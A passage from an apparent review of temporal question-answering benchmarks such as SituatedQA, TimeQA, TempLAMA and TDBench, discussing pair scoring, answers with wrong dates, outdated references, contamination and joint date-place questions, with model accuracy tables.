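Even a pair score doesn't show why a model failed. A model that lacks the fact of Ronaldo's move gets zero, and so does one that has the fact but answers without using the year. A model that narrows the answer to the two correct clubs but picks between them at random gets 25% of pairs right. Errors in the reference answers also lower pair scores more than single-question scores. If one reference in ten were wrong, a perfect model would score 90% on single questions but only 81% on pairs.

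SituatedQA, TimeQA and TempLAMA already contain many suitable pairs, so researchers could calculate pair scores without collecting new data. AmbigQA's original questions have no stated context to vary, but the disambiguated versions of each question can be scored as a group. Su and Cardie did this when they counted how often GPT-4.1 got every reading right.

### Right answers with wrong dates

A model can also name the right person or team but be wrong about when the fact held. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* measures this with TDBench, which generates questions from databases whose rows have start and end dates.

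The method relies on rules that hold at any one time. For example, a country and an office together determine one officeholder, although that person changes over the years. A program turns such a rule into a database query, adds a condition on the dates, and runs the query to get the answer. The conditions cover 13 ways two periods can be related, such as one containing or overlapping the other. GPT-4o then puts the query into ordinary English, which it did correctly 91.5% of the time.

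The researchers told the models to state the dates behind their answers, and another language model checked those dates. One test asked about current facts, such as who the monarch of Sweden is. These are the results for questions based on Wikipedia data, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and right date | Right answers with a wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
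| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 22.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 29.6% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% | 12% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9% | 30.9% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% | 53% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7% | 34.1% | 46% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 26.1% | 47% |
| Average | 56.9% | 35.2% | 38% |

On average, 21.7% of replies combined a right answer with a wrong date, which is about 38% of the right answers. Checking the date also changes the ranking, since GPT-4o gave the most right answers but Llama 3.1 70B gave the most right answers with correct dates. All eight models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

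A wrong date here doesn't prove that a model ignored time, since someone can know who the king of Sweden is without knowing when he came to the throne. The checking model was also wrong in about 9% of the cases that people reviewed, which is enough to matter for a gap as small as Llama's.

A second test gives stronger evidence because the prompt included the relevant database rows, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the questions required reasoning about dates. On questions with exactly one answer, the eight models gave the right answer 58.0% of the time on average, and the right answer with the right dates 40.6% of the time. So about 30% of the right answers came with wrong dates, even though the dates were in the prompt.

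Models made a related mistake on questions without an answer. No US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001, but when asked whose did, one model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January itself. It probably matched the date without applying "half a year before". Accuracy on such questions ranged from 7.8% for Mixtral to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

Researchers could add a date check to TimeQA and TempLAMA, since both are built from facts with start and end dates. For example, when asked which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2019, a model would have to give both Juventus and the year he joined, 2018. Most AmbigQA questions have no such dates.

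### Weaknesses the datasets share

Most TimeQA and TempLAMA answers remain correct because the questions specify a date. Ronaldo's club in 2012, for example, will always be Real Madrid. Fixed answers become outdated when the question has no date, as in all of SituatedQA's tests of the "current" answer, which refer to February 2021.

Jiang and colleagues estimate how quickly this happens in five other datasets. By July 2025, the share of time-sensitive questions with an outdated answer ranged from 24.19% in Natural Questions to 63.78% in BoolQ. Even in SelfAware, published in 2023, the share was 28.26%. SelfAware still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

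Those figures probably include some errors. Jiang and colleagues counted any mismatch between the old answer and the one their search system found, and reviewers judged only 89.52% of a sample of the system's answers correct. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful, because even random yes/no answers would differ from a balanced set of references only half the time.

Keeping a dataset current is expensive. RealTimeQA, which had people write questions from each week's news, stopped updating because of the cost. TDBench can generate new questions from its database, but someone still has to keep the database up to date.

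The fixed periods also limit what the datasets can test. TempLAMA stops in 2020, so it can't show whether a model from 2026 knows about recent changes or uses recent dates correctly. It also can't show much about earlier decades, where accuracy may differ. On TDBench's questions about countries, models given no documents gradually did better as the dates moved from 1985 to 2010.

Test questions may also have ended up in the training data of newer models, since all four datasets are publicly available. TempLAMA's separation of training and test subjects doesn't prevent a later model from being trained on the test queries and answers found online. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much this raises scores on the four datasets.

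A model may also have learned the facts before it reads the documents. In tests by Zhou, Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o scored about half as high on easy TimeQA questions without the article as with it. Some of that score may come from correctly declining to answer, and the rest could come from general knowledge or memorized test questions. Using invented facts avoids both general knowledge and memorization, and TDBench includes a test with made-up medical data. With real facts, a tester can at least change the date in a published question, for example from 2012 to 2014.

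The reference answers are also incomplete. Missing readings in AmbigQA can lower a system's score, while missing start dates in TempLAMA can raise it, so one overall correction wouldn't work.

All four datasets are in English and depend on Wikipedia or Wikidata. SituatedQA took some questions from TyDi QA, which covers 11 languages, but used only the English ones. Results on the four datasets might not hold for other languages or sources. On TDBench's questions about current facts, the eight models averaged 56.9% for Wikipedia data, 83.5% for same-sex marriage laws and 28.6% for Netflix shows. Granite 3.1 8B answered the most questions about the laws correctly, at 90.1%, but came fifth on the Wikipedia questions. Only 28.6% of its replies about the laws had both the right answer and the right date, so scoring answers alone can be misleading.

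None of the four datasets varies date and place together. Zhang and Choi say they kept the two apart for simplicity. Yet "Who is the prime minister?" depends on both:

| | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Stephen Harper | Justin Trudeau |
| United Kingdom | David Cameron | Theresa May |

A model could do well on both halves of SituatedQA by using the date when given only a date and the place when given only a place, yet still ignore the date when given both. If it defaulted to 2018, it would answer "Justin Trudeau" for Canada and "Theresa May" for the United Kingdom whatever the year, and be right in two of the four cells in this table. Requiring all four answers to be correct would reveal the fault.
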